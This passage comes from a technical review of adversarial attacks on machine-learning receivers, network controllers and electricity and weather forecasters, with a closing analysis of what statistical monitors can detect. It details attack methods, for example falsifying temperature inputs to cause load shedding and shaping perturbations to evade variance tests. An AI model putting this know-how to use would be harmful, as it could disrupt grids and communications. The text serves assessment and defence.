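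In the black-box tests, the attacker knew the number of bits and samples and the kind of path, but nothing about the target's networks. A perturbation computed on one autoencoder raised the block error rate of three similar ones from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.0%. The error rate of a convolutional autoencoder, which had a quite different design, rose from 2.4% to 8.7%. The perturbation was 6 decibels below the signal, and the signal energy per bit was 4 decibels above the noise density.

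It is hard to tell from those units how strong the interference was. For the three systems, they correspond to a PNR of about −4 decibels, or about −1 if the paper's stated noise power is taken literally. Random noise of that strength would also cause many errors. At the lower figure, it would raise the total noise by about 1.3 decibels, which for a system with 16 equally separated signals would increase a block error rate of 2.5% to about 7%. The paper compares its results only with clean reception, so most of the rise in errors could come from the added power. The result is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation computed for one design also works against another.

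A more elaborate black-box attack evolved perturbations on several substitute autoencoders together, then extracted the direction the perturbations had most in common. The table gives block error rates at a much better signal quality, with the energy per bit 14 decibels above the noise density, where the system would be highly reliable without an attack.

| Substitute autoencoders | Block error rate under attack | Computing time |
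|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 1.9 minutes |
| 4 | 0.05% | 4.3 minutes |
| 6 | 0.6% | 5.8 minutes |
| 10 | 1.4% | 10.3 minutes |
| 14 | 1.4% | 11.3 minutes |

All of this ran on an ordinary Intel Core i5 computer. A tester who tried only one substitute model would have reported an error rate less than a hundredth of the rate with ten. Keeping the model's parameters secret is therefore a poor defence if outsiders know enough about the system to train their own copies.

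But this attack would be perceptible. At that signal quality, even the lowest of the study's three power limits puts the perturbation at least 1.4 decibels above the noise, so the two together would be more than twice as strong as the noise alone.

Ho and colleagues also simulated fading, errors in the attacker's estimate of the path, and mismatches in timing and frequency. The attack added errors in every case, though fewer when the path greatly weakened the perturbation. The group says these simulations do not replace trials with real radios.

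The systems are also very small, choosing among 8, 16 or 64 messages, while one block in a mobile network can hold thousands of bits with error correction spread across them. Finding one perturbation that works for all 16 messages does not prove that a single perturbation could work for every picture or text that a larger system might carry. Each kind of data would need a separate test, and for pictures the tester would have to measure the damage to the content instead of counting wrong blocks.

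### Several attackers and a claim of undetectability

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, simulated four attackers, each with 16 antennas and each targeting a different receiver. One neural network set each attacker's power. A second generated the perturbations from random numbers and information about the signal paths. During training, a third tried to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones. The attackers were synchronised with the transmitter and receivers, and a central controller knew the receivers' positions and had estimates of the paths. *Intelligent Disruption* presents this well-informed attack as a worst case.

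Their method had a higher success rate than five others, and its rate varied least as the paths changed. However, the formula for success counts every wrong message, including those that noise alone would have caused. An assessor can't say how much harm the attack added without knowing the error rate before it.

The claim that the attack is undetectable is even weaker. The paper measures detectability by the distance between the attacked signal and the clean signal, but a real receiver never has the clean signal for comparison. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate or detection power for any monitor.

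The part of the method that was meant to provide stealth is also odd. It sets the attackers' power to maximise the product, over all receivers, of

received perturbation power ÷ (leakage from the other attackers + noise power).

The power control keeps the attackers from interfering with one another, but it favours a perturbation that is strong compared with the noise. With a single attacker there is no leakage, so the formula calls for full power. In the paper's own comparison, the perturbation generator without the power control stayed closer to the clean signal than the full method did, but had a lower success rate. The power control seems to have caused more errors while also making the signal more visible.

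### Comparison with jamming at equal power

Ho and colleagues compared their white-box attack with random jamming of the same power. The attacker knew everything about the decoder and lined up the perturbation exactly. Both figures in each row are approximate.

| System | Power relative to the signal | Errors from the perturbation | Errors from jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits in 7 samples | −2 dB | 20% | 0.9% |
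| 3 bits in 5 samples | −6 dB | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The perturbation caused about 20 times as many errors in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. But 0.1% of blocks is a small loss for a network that routinely resends one in ten. One attack can cause many times more errors than another while both leave the service usable, so an operator should look at the error rate before the ratio.

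A fixed perturbation also has an advantage over random jamming that a more targeted jammer would share. A jammer can concentrate on the reference signals that a receiver uses to estimate its channel, which does more harm per watt than spreading noise evenly across the whole signal. Comparing the perturbation with this kind of jamming would be fairer, but neither Ho and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report such a comparison.

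Random noise was a poor attack on modulation classifiers too, and Kim and colleagues point out that sending it from more antennas doesn't help. The √n gap between aligned and random changes means that random noise would need about n times the power for the same effect. The classifier's 128 complex samples make 256 real numbers, so random noise would need about 256 times the power, or 24 decibels more. A seven-sample autoencoder has only 14 numbers, which reduces the difference to 11 decibels. A computed perturbation therefore has a larger advantage over random noise on longer inputs, at least as long as the attacker can keep it aligned.

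### What alignment would demand of a real attacker

Keeping the adversarial perturbation aligned with the signal is the hard part. On a 20-megahertz channel, a receiver takes roughly one sample every 50 nanoseconds, and a radio wave travels 15 metres in that time. An attacker who misjudges the length of a path by 15 metres therefore misaligns the perturbation by one sample.

Small errors in phase matter more. At 3.5 gigahertz the wavelength is 8.6 centimetres, so changing the length of the path by 2.1 centimetres turns the phase by 90°, enough to cancel the push towards the boundary in the two-message example. Somebody walking with a phone covers that distance in about 14 milliseconds. The clocks of the two transmitters also drift apart. If their frequencies differ by one part in ten million, the phase between them turns by 90° in 0.7 milliseconds. The attacker would have to measure the path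 repeatedly, and if the receiver never transmits on that frequency, an outsider has no signal from which to measure it.

To design an attack for one particular signal, the attacker would also have to know the signal before it was sent, or else intercept it, compute the perturbation and transmit it within 6.4 microseconds, the duration of 128 samples at a sampling rate of 20 megahertz. Kim's group considered this impractical, so it turned to fixed perturbations.

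Computing speed also matters in the scheme with four attackers. Jiang and colleagues report that generating the perturbation took 0.57 seconds on average, while the other methods in the comparison took between 0.55 seconds and an hour. If the 0.57 seconds is for one signal, a pedestrian would have moved about ten wavelengths before the perturbation was ready. Faster hardware could shorten the delay.

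A fixed perturbation needs much less precision. Ho and colleagues report that even randomly shifted versions of their perturbations typically caused substantial errors on the autoencoders they were computed from, so an attacker might not need to know exactly where each block starts. In the two-message example, the perturbation with a random phase also caused four times as many errors as jamming, though only a quarter as many as the aimed one.

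The realistic threat to a learned receiver is therefore a fixed, repeated perturbation that works moderately well most of the time. The highly successful white-box attacks assume the attacker knows the timing and signal paths, which an outsider would struggle to learn, particularly if the receiver moves. A stationary receiver with a clear view of its surroundings, such as a power company's rooftop terminal, is easier to attack than a phone in a pocket because its signal paths change slowly.

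### Controllers in open radio access networks

Some machine learning models in a wireless network don't take radio waveforms as input. An open radio access network, or O-RAN, lets an operator combine base-station equipment from different suppliers. Its controllers run applications, some from third parties, that adjust the network on timescales from ten milliseconds to several minutes. An application might move phones to a less crowded cell or change how cells share capacity.

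These applications read measurements such as signal strength and traffic load, often from a shared database. An attacker could alter them by taking over another application with permission to write to the database, or by making phones send false reports. The input is then simply

z′ = z + δ,

where z is the list of true measurements. There is no path to estimate and no phase to match, which makes this much more like the weather case than like an attack on a receiver. The block error rates from autoencoder simulations can't be carried over to it.

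Rounding limits how small a perturbation can be. A 5G phone reports signal strength in steps of one decibel, so a smaller change often disappears and a larger one appears as at least one full step. A compromised application that writes directly to the database could insert values between the steps, unless the database rejects them. A tester should allow only changes that the real reporting format can represent, and then compare their effects with those of random changes of the same size.

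Tests should measure the effect on users, such as dropped calls and the speed of the slowest connections. A controller's wrong decision can hardly matter if the neighbouring cell works equally well. But a controller can also repeat a small mistake many times a minute, moving phones back and forth between two cells, and a test of single decisions would miss this.

### A bench test for a learned receiver

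A supplier can test a receiver through cables instead of antennas, so no interference escapes and the tester controls g, τ and the noise exactly. The tests should cover the range of signal quality in which the receiver normally operates, and the PNR could run from −20 to 0 decibels.

At each level, the tester would measure the error rate with no interference, with random noise, with a perfectly aligned perturbation, and with the same perturbation at random delays and phases. The tester should repeat these four measurements on a conventional receiver and add a perturbation computed for that receiver's own decision boundaries. Without this addition, the comparison would unfairly favour the conventional receiver.

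Measuring a low error rate accurately requires many blocks. To measure a block error rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value, a tester has to collect around 100 errors, which takes about 100,000 blocks. At 10,000 blocks a second, that is ten seconds of transmission, so testers have little reason to rely on only a few hundred blocks.

If only the perfectly aligned perturbation does more harm than random noise, the operator can concentrate on jamming and on protecting the receiver's internal data. If the randomly shifted version also does more harm than noise, and harms the learned receiver more than the conventional one, the supplier has found a weakness that an outsider with a modest transmitter might exploit.

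## Testing electricity forecasts and tracing the harm

A wrong forecast does harm only when somebody acts on it, so an assessor has to trace the model's output to the decisions that depend on it. The power grid is a good case to study because researchers can simulate how its operators turn forecasts into decisions. The grid also depends on weather forecasts and on the communication links that carry its meter readings and instructions.

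### From a weather forecast to a running power plant

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. Operators forecast demand largely from temperature, because people heat and cool their buildings, and forecast renewable output from wind speed and sunshine. Below its maximum, a turbine's output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a wind of 8.5 m/s yields about 20% more power than one of 8 m/s. Other plants have to supply the rest:

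net demand = demand − wind output − solar output.

Errors in these forecasts can add up. If demand turns out 200 megawatts (MW) higher than forecast and wind output 300 MW lower, other plants have to supply an extra 500 MW. A single false weather forecast could cause both errors by making a cold, still evening look mild and windy.

Some power plants take many hours to start, so operators choose a day ahead which ones will run (unit commitment). On the day, they divide the actual demand among the running plants (economic dispatch). They also keep some capacity in reserve for forecast errors and breakdowns. If the reserve runs out, the last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the grid.

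### Altered temperatures in demand forecasts

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) simulated an attack along this whole chain in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They trained three neural networks to predict Switzerland's hourly demand from past demand, the calendar and day-ahead temperature forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. They then changed the temperatures by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C). Utilities often get these temperatures from an online service, so an attacker could alter the forecast on its way to the utility without tampering with a satellite or a weather model.

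Both attacks were black-box. One computed the perturbation on a substitute network. The other submitted trial inputs to the real network and estimated its gradient from the forecasts it returned. This is possible if a company sells demand forecasts as an online service. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

| Network | Unaltered temperatures | Attack through a substitute | Attack through trial inputs |
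|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM, a recurrent type with longer memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute model learned from the same data as its target, which helped the attacker. The temperature changes were also far larger than those in the GenCast experiment. They were about the size of an ordinary day-ahead forecast error, so a utility might not find them odd, but comparing the received forecast with the provider's original would easily reveal them.

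Chen and colleagues fed the false demand forecasts into a simulated grid with seven generators and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. Over ten weeks, attacks that lowered the forecast led to load shedding on 27% to 31% of days. On 86% to 90% of days, the running plants could not change their output fast enough to follow demand.

The group then added power lines and separate local forecasts in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019). No load shedding occurred with unaltered forecasts. In a small standard test network, an attacker who knew the network's layout and changed temperatures by up to 5 °F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Altering the forecast for one location was enough on more than 40 days.

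More recent studies look at other inputs and other kinds of model. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, consider attackers who control some electricity meters and falsify the consumption history that a forecaster learns from at run time. These forecasters are large models trained in advance on many kinds of data, and they can predict a new customer's demand with little or no further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) attacked six such models, using their officially released parameters and data sets that included one on electricity. A utility that adopted one of these models unchanged would give an attacker white-box access.

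An attacker may not need access to the forecasting model. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, built a model to forecast a single customer's electricity consumption 12 hours ahead, with an average error of 6.53% on clean data. In tests on standard data sets, attacks computed without access to the forecaster caused at least 33% more error than a gradient-based attack, but that attack took small steps, which makes it a weak comparison.

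### A worked example: from temperature to a shortage

In the Swiss tests, changing the temperatures by up to 1 °F moved the demand forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours. Changes of up to 4 °F could lower it by more than 1,000 MW. Suppose actual demand will be 9,000 MW and the operator commits just enough plants to cover the forecast plus a 3% reserve.

| Largest temperature change | Forecast demand | Reserve | Committed capacity | Shortage |
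|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 MW | 270 MW | 9,270 MW | None |
| 1 °F (0.6 °C) | 8,500 MW | 255 MW | 8,755 MW | 245 MW |
| 4 °F (2.2 °C) | 8,000 MW | 240 MW | 8,240 MW | 760 MW |

A fall of about 262 MW in the forecast would use up the whole reserve. Scaling down the two results above gives an estimate of 0.3 to 0.6 °C for the temperature change needed to cause that fall.

These sensitivities describe how the attacked network responds in its most sensitive hours, and real demand responds much less to temperature. At 500 MW per °F (900 MW per °C), a change of 3.3 °C would move Swiss demand across its whole usual range, from 6,500 to 9,500 MW, yet Swiss temperatures vary far more than that over a year. Ordinary temperature errors don't have this effect on the network either, since its error was only 1.58% with real day-ahead weather forecasts. The attack works by choosing the temperature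 errors for each hour and city so that their effects add up.

The table also overstates how often a shortage would occur. Plant capacity comes in large blocks, so the operator usually commits more than the rule requires. This may be why the simulation shed load on fewer than a third of days.

The choice of reserve matters even more. One of the simulated generators could supply 1,500 MW, so a reserve of 270 MW could not have covered its breakdown. Many grids hold enough reserve to replace their largest plant. With a reserve of 1,500 MW, the 4 °F attack would have left 9,500 MW of committed capacity for a demand of 9,000 MW. The attack would have caused no outage, but it would have made the grid less safe by leaving only 500 MW to cover a breakdown. An assessor should repeat the calculation with the operator's reserve rule and the response of its forecasting model.

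### Wind and solar forecasts

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues attacked two neural networks by changing forecast wind speeds by at most about 0.5 m/s. One network predicted the output of a single wind farm from a short series of wind speeds. The other predicted the output of all Germany's wind turbines from wind speed maps with 100 by 85 points. The errors below are percentages of installed capacity.

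| Forecast | Unaltered wind speeds | Random changes | Computed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farm | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Whole of Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |

Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2021, so an error of 46% would be about 30 gigawatts. A real change in the wind as small as the one in the attack could not have such an effect. The researchers limited the change so that it should never alter a typical turbine's output by more than 10% of its maximum. A model that respected this physical relationship between wind and output would have had an error of at most about 15% under attack.

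The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference between the two networks. The German model uses five hourly maps for each prediction, or 42,500 wind speeds, while the attacker could change only eight in the single-farm model. For a weighted sum of n inputs, aligned changes would have √n times the effect of random ones, or about 206 times for the German model and three times for the single-farm model. The more accurate model was also by far the easier to attack, so a buyer who compared only their ordinary errors would have chosen the more vulnerable one.

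The attacker could also make the German forecast rise, fall, stay level or zigzag. To do the same to the single-farm model, Heinrich and colleagues had to change wind speeds by up to about 10 m/s in the example they show. The false wind speeds often had the same shape as the false power forecast, as expected of a model that had learned how wind drives a turbine.

These attacks altered a finished wind forecast. Imgrund and colleagues instead altered the starting data of a weather model, which raised the forecast wind by an average of 30.7 m/s, about 60 times the change allowed in the German test. That does not show that altering the starting data could reproduce the German attack, which needed a precise pattern of changes across the whole map. Neither group tested whether a weather model could be made to produce such a pattern. A falsely forecast gale could also lower the power forecast, since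 most turbines shut down in very strong winds.

An attacker has less freedom to alter solar forecasts at night, when any predicted output above zero is obviously false. Daytime forecasts also contain natural errors, which a solar operator must measure before it can tell how much error an attack adds. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) tested models in five US climate zones with realistic weather-forecast errors instead of attacks. Models built from decision trees were the most accurate with ideal inputs but lost accuracy rapidly as the errors grew, while some neural networks lost less.

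### Why a larger forecast error can do less harm

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) simulated factories that save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. The factories rely on a neural network that predicts the next day's German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and from the previous day's prices. The attacks altered these inputs.

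One attack simply made the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other tried to turn the day's price curve upside down, with the target

false price = daily average − 3 × (predicted price − daily average).

The first attack caused two to three times as much forecast error, but the second cost the factories more. Suppose electricity will cost €50 in one hour and €100 in the next. A forecast that adds €60 to both prices is wrong by €60 each time, but the factory still picks the cheaper hour. If the forecast instead swaps the two prices, it is wrong by only €50 each time, but the factory buys in the more expensive hour.

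Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person looking at the data could miss changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations. Within that limit, the factories kept about 90% of their savings. The most flexible factory normally saved 8.3% of its electricity costs, so the attack would have cost it roughly 0.8% of its bill. With changes of 0.5 standard deviations, the upside-down forecast wiped out its savings. The test covered only one month, November 2024, and one price model.

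Average costs can also hide the worst hours. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) used data from the Texas grid to simulate attacks with a 3% perturbation limit. In most hours the cost hardly changed, and in some it fell, but a few hours were extremely vulnerable. An assessor should therefore report the worst hours alongside the average.

### False alarms

An inflated demand forecast is a false alarm that makes the grid operator start plants it doesn't need. In the Swiss simulation, small temperature changes added little cost, mostly for extra start-ups. Larger changes sometimes produced a completely different schedule and added about $290,000 to $360,000, four to five times the normal hourly cost of $72,000. If that was the extra cost for a whole day, it raised the day's bill by 17% to 21%.

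Later forecasts usually limit the damage, because the operator can cancel a start-up when the next forecast looks normal. This fails if the attacker alters the later forecasts too, or if the decision is hard to reverse. Some large plants must run for many hours once started. A city that has evacuated because of a false hurricane forecast has already suffered most of the harm by the time the forecast changes.

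The loss of trust may matter more than the financial loss, because people who have prepared for several false storms might ignore a real one. However, none of these experiments measured how operators or the public respond to repeated false alarms caused by an attack.

### Concealed events

Hiding a real event is more dangerous, because people who expect nothing unusual don't prepare. On a grid, the event might be a surge in demand or a sudden drop in wind. The load-shedding figures from the two Swiss studies are the best available measurements of this harm, but in both simulations the operator could not start another plant after the day-ahead decision. Real operators watch demand minute by minute and receive new forecasts throughout the day. They can start fast gas or hydroelectric plants, import power or pay large customers to use less. The simulations therefore probably overstate how often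 a grid with these options would shed load.

These options help only if there is enough time to use them. If the correct forecast arrives six hours before a shortage and the spare plant needs eight hours to start, the plant will not be ready in time. Imports may also be unavailable during a regional cold spell, when neighbouring countries need their own power.

Reserves can also fail if an attacker pushes forecasts for several regions in the same direction. Operators often set reserves according to past forecast errors, which partly cancel between regions. If ten regions each have an independent error of about 100 MW, the combined error is typically √10 × 100, or about 316 MW. An attacker who shifted all ten forecasts the same way by 100 MW would cause a combined error of 1,000 MW, even though no single region's error looked unusual.

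Margins are thinnest after a blackout. Heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours all start at once, so demand is temporarily higher than normal. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, describe this with the formula

P(t) = P₀(1 + a·e^(−(t − t₀)/τ)),

where P₀ is normal demand, t₀ is the time when power returns, a is the size of the surge and τ is how long it takes to fade. If a is 1 and τ is one hour, demand is twice its normal level at first and still 37% above normal an hour later.

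Chao and colleagues altered only the few weather inputs that most affected the demand forecast, then used the resulting forecast to plan how a local network would reconnect its customers. In simulation, some stages of the plan became impossible because the available generators could not meet demand or increase their output fast enough. Such a network may be running on local batteries and solar panels, without power from neighbouring networks, so a forecast error that a national grid would compensate for could leave a hospital without power for longer.

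For storms and heat waves, the evidence covers only the forecast, not the resulting harm. Imgrund and colleagues showed that an attack could hide such events from GenCast, but did not estimate how many people would miss a warning. Satellite pictures and other forecasts would often reveal a storm anyway, although perhaps too late for an evacuation that takes two days.

### Small, repeated biases

If a trader could shift electricity prices by €1 per megawatt-hour in a direction known in advance, a position of 200 MW in every hour of the year would earn about €1.75 million. These trades might look ordinary, unlike the Paris bets, which stood out because of their long odds.

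The evidence is weakest for market manipulation. Kortmann and Cramer measured a factory's losses but not a trader's potential gains, and their price forecasts did not affect the market price. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that attackers could manipulate demand to move local electricity prices. Deng and colleagues imagine an attacker who falsifies a forecast to show rain over a farming region, so that farmers delay planting and the attacker's investments rise in value. Both sources describe a possible motive but do not estimate the profit.

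Competition limits what such a trader could earn, because rivals who use other forecasts would trade against the false price and push it back towards its proper level. Forecasting companies also compare their predictions with what happened and correct any lasting average error. These safeguards are weaker when most of the market buys its forecasts from the same supplier, or when the attacker biases forecasts for only a few valuable hours and changes the direction of the bias from day to day. Reserves and control-room staff offer little protection here, because the power supply continues and nobody has a reason to investigate.

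## Calculating what a monitor could detect

A monitor is software that checks incoming data and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Most monitors reduce each batch of data to a single number, such as its average squared error, and compare it with a threshold. The false-alarm rate, written α, is the share of clean inputs the monitor flags, and the detection power is the share of altered inputs it flags. A higher threshold lowers both, so neither figure means much without the other. A monitor that ignored the data and flagged 1% of inputs at random would have a detection power of 1%.

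### Small changes spread over many values

Suppose a monitor receives n independent errors that follow a bell curve, and the operator knows their variance (the square of their standard deviation) exactly. A perturbation unrelated to these errors raises the variance by a fraction r. The monitor can average the squared errors and divide by the known variance. Clean data give a result close to 1, with a typical scatter of √(2/n), and altered data give a result close to 1 + r. If the operator sets the threshold z scatters above 1, then

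detection power ≈ 1 − Φ(z − r√(n/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value lies below x. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, z is 2.33. The power reaches 50% when r√(n/2) equals z.

A GenCast weather state holds about 5 million values, so √(n/2) is about 1,581. The laboratory attack on GenCast produced false extremes of wind and temperature with a budget of about 0.08%, which can be interpreted in the two ways described earlier. If the standard deviation of the added noise is 0.08% of the normal standard deviation, r is 0.0008², or 0.00000064. If the total standard deviation rises by 0.08%, r is 1.0008² − 1, or about 0.0016, which is 2,500 times as large.

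| False-alarm rate | Power if the added noise is 0.08% of normal | Power if the total rises by 0.08% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 81% |
| 1% | 1% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 0.0005% | 0.0005% | 3% |

With the smaller perturbation, the monitor does no better than flagging inputs at random. To detect it 90% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate, a centre would need about 64 trillion independent values, or 8,700 years of data at four analyses a day. The same monitor would catch more than half of the attacks that use the larger perturbation.

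### The detection test on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues ran this kind of variance test on their own attack and two rival attacks, using the smallest perturbation each needed to produce a false extreme. They assumed that the natural noise was constant and that the defender knew its variance exactly.

| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
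| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| AdvDM | Over 99.99% | 99.92% | Over 99.99% |

In their slides, Imgrund and colleagues label these figures "detection probabilities", which suggests they measure detection power. Neither the paper nor the slides give the false-alarm rate or the number of values tested, but the results narrow down both.

Extra noise can only make an alarm more likely, so the power of this test cannot be lower than its false-alarm rate. The power for rain was 0.20%, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.20%, well below the 1% or 5% that statisticians often use.

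Given the result for DP-Attacker, the test must have treated the percentage as the rise in the total standard deviation. On average, DP-Attacker produced extreme temperatures within the 0.25% budget. If the percentage were the size of the added noise, the power would be about 0.21% at a false-alarm rate of 0.20%, far below 46%. A rise of 0.08% corresponds to added noise of √(1.0008² − 1), or 4%, of the normal standard deviation.

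The published figures fit a calculation over the whole state of 5 million values. At a false-alarm rate of 0.0005%, the formula then gives a power of 3.0% for a rise of 0.08% and 0.19% for a rise of 0.048%. The second rise is consistent with the measured threshold for rain, which was somewhere below 0.05%. The number of values can't have been 65,160, the number of grid points for a single variable, because the power for wind could not then reach 3% while the power for rain was only 0.2%, unless the false gales had needed more than the full 0.25% budget. The match with 5 million values is much better but only approximate, because the published figures summarise many places and dates.

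If this reconstruction is right, the low detection rates are largely due to a very strict threshold. At four tests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.0005% means one false alarm in about 137 years. A centre that accepted a 1% false-alarm rate would detect 58% of the attacks on wind under the same ideal assumptions. The finding that detection stays below 3.1% is therefore not a general limit on what a monitor could detect.

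The ideal assumptions favour the defender, however, and relaxing them lowers the monitor's power to detect an attack. Errors at neighbouring grid points are correlated, so 5 million values carry much less information than 5 million independent ones. If they carried only as much information as 50,000 independent values, the power at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall from 58% to 1.9%.

The monitor also needs the errors, which are the differences between the data and the true weather, but nobody knows the true weather. It could use the differences between the readings and the short-range forecast, called departures, but these contain the errors of both. In the earlier thermometer example, the departures had five times the variance of the background error. A perturbation of the same size would raise their variance by only a fifth as much in percentage terms, and the power would fall from 58% to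 3.4%.

The natural variance also changes with the weather. If a centre knew it only to within 1% either way, it could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 2%, however many values it tested. Noise with a standard deviation 14% of the natural one would raise the variance by slightly less than that, and the GenCast attack needed only 4%. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not viable for weather forecasting. For a test of total variance, uncertainty about the natural variance supports that conclusion better than their 3% figure does.

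### Attackers who see the natural errors first

The variance test assumes that the perturbation is independent of the natural errors. An attacker who sees those errors before choosing the perturbation can make it harder to detect. Suppose two natural errors are 3 and 4, and the attacker replaces them with 5 and 0. The squares of each pair add up to 25. If two independent errors come from the same bell curve centred on zero and are plotted as a point on a graph, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. So if the attacker picks the new direction at random, the new pair is exactly as plausible as the old one.

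Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, proves a general version of this. For n errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a perturbation of total size R, the attacker can ensure that every possible test satisfies

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − P(total size of the errors < R/2).

Random guessing gives a sum of 1, so a test is useful only if its sum is well below 1. Five million errors have a total size very close to √5,000,000, or 2,236. The probability on the right therefore stays near zero until R approaches twice that, 4,472, where the typical change to each value is almost two standard deviations. The result holds even if the defender knows the attacker's strategy.

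Smirnov also considers an attacker who must move every value up or down by the same amount. For 5 million values and changes of half a standard deviation, his construction keeps the sum of a monitor's false-alarm and missed-attack rates above about 98%. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would then detect the attack at most 3% of the time. An attacker who made changes of the same size without seeing the errors would raise the variance by 25%, and the simple variance test would catch it practically every time.

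To use this method on a weather analysis, the attacker would have to know the analysis's errors, which requires knowing the true weather. But if the monitor tests departures from a short-range forecast, a satellite operator could calculate roughly what the monitor will receive, because the operator has its own readings and may have a good copy of the forecast.

Smirnov's attacker stays undetectable by giving the altered errors the same distribution as clean ones, so the attack cannot change how often a given forecast occurs. If natural errors produce a false gale forecast on 1% of calm days, the altered errors do too. An attack that produces one on 90% of calm days must leave some statistical trace. In principle, a monitor could detect it by flagging every gale forecast for a calm day, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%.

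But when the forecast comes out, nobody knows whether the day will be calm. The defender needs a second estimate of the weather whose errors the attacker doesn't control, so independent measurements can improve detection more than a cleverer statistic applied to the same data.

### Uncertain noise in a radio receiver

An energy detector, the radio version of the variance test, averages the received power and raises an alarm if the average is too high. If the operator knew the noise power exactly, the detector could catch 99% of perturbations with a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of −10 decibels after listening for only about 0.1 milliseconds, at a 1% false-alarm rate, on a 20-megahertz channel with no other signal.

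Real noise power drifts with temperature and differs between devices. Suppose the operator knows it only to within 0.5 decibels either way, which is a factor ρ of 1.122. A noisy receiver without an attack may then measure 1.122 times the nominal power. A quiet receiver measures 0.891 times the nominal power, and a perturbation worth 0.231 brings it to exactly the same 1.122. Longer averaging measures the 1.122 more precisely but can't show which case produced it. An energy detector therefore cannot reliably find a perturbation weaker than

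ρ − 1/ρ

times the noise power. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, call such a limit an SNR wall, where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. Below the wall, a detector fails to be robust no matter how long it listens.

| Uncertainty in the noise power | Weakest perturbation an energy detector can reliably find |
|---|---|
| ±0.1 dB | −13.4 dB |
| ±0.5 dB | −6.4 dB |
| ±1 dB | −3.3 dB |

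A detector with an uncertainty of 0.5 decibels might never detect a perturbation at −10 decibels. If the same detector were calibrated to within 0.1 decibels, it would need about 0.4 milliseconds to detect it.

Simulations of spectrum sensing, in which a radio checks whether anyone else is using a channel, show that slight uncertainty about noise can sharply reduce detection. *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for OFDM* (2010) describes an energy detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected over 99% of signals despite timing, frequency and circuit errors, but only about 10% when the noise power was uncertain by 0.33 decibels. Its threshold had to be high enough for the noisiest receiver it might be in, so it missed most signals in quieter ones.

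These studies look for a signal in an otherwise empty channel. Detection is harder for a receiver under attack because it is also picking up the signal it wants. If the wanted signal is ten times as strong as the noise and the operator can predict the total to within 0.5 decibels, the smallest detectable addition is 11 × 0.231 = 2.5 times the noise power, a PNR of +4 decibels. Subtracting the decoded signal and measuring what remains would help, but errors in the channel estimate leave some of the wanted signal behind, and a block that the receiver fails to decode can't be subtracted accurately.

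An operator who is uncertain of the noise level can use several antennas. A transmitter's signal makes the samples from all of them vary together, while each antenna's noise is independent. Suppose two antennas each have a noise power of 1 and both receive the same signal, in step, with a power of 0.1. Adding their outputs and dividing by √2 gives an average power of 1.2. Subtracting one output from the other and dividing by √2 cancels the signal and gives 1.0. These two powers are the eigenvalues of the antennas' covariance matrix, and their ratio is 1.2 with the signal and 1 without it. Doubling the noise in both antennas leaves the ratio without a signal at 1, so the operator doesn't need to know the noise power.

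*Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) compared this method with energy detection in simulation. When the noise power was uncertain by 0.5 to 2 decibels, the energy detector's false alarm rate was far above the intended 10%, and extra samples hardly improved its detection. The eigenvalue method's false alarm rate stayed close to the intended level, and its detection improved with more samples.

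The eigenvalue method assumes that noise samples are unrelated to one another, but a receiver's filters make them slightly related, which engineers call noise colouring. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that uncertainty about the amount of colouring creates an SNR wall for this method too. The method therefore requires knowing the noise's structure instead of its power, and the structure may be easier to measure and keep stable.

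The receiver would need more antennas to look for an attacker beneath a wanted signal. With three antennas and one wanted transmitter, two of the three eigenvalues should equal the noise power, and a second transmitter would raise one of them. Echoes that arrive at different times can also raise that eigenvalue, so an operator would have to test the method at the site.

### Changes that fit the monitor's own model

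Grid operators can't measure everything directly. They estimate the state of the network, such as the voltage at each point, from a set of meters. The usual equation is

m = Hx + e,

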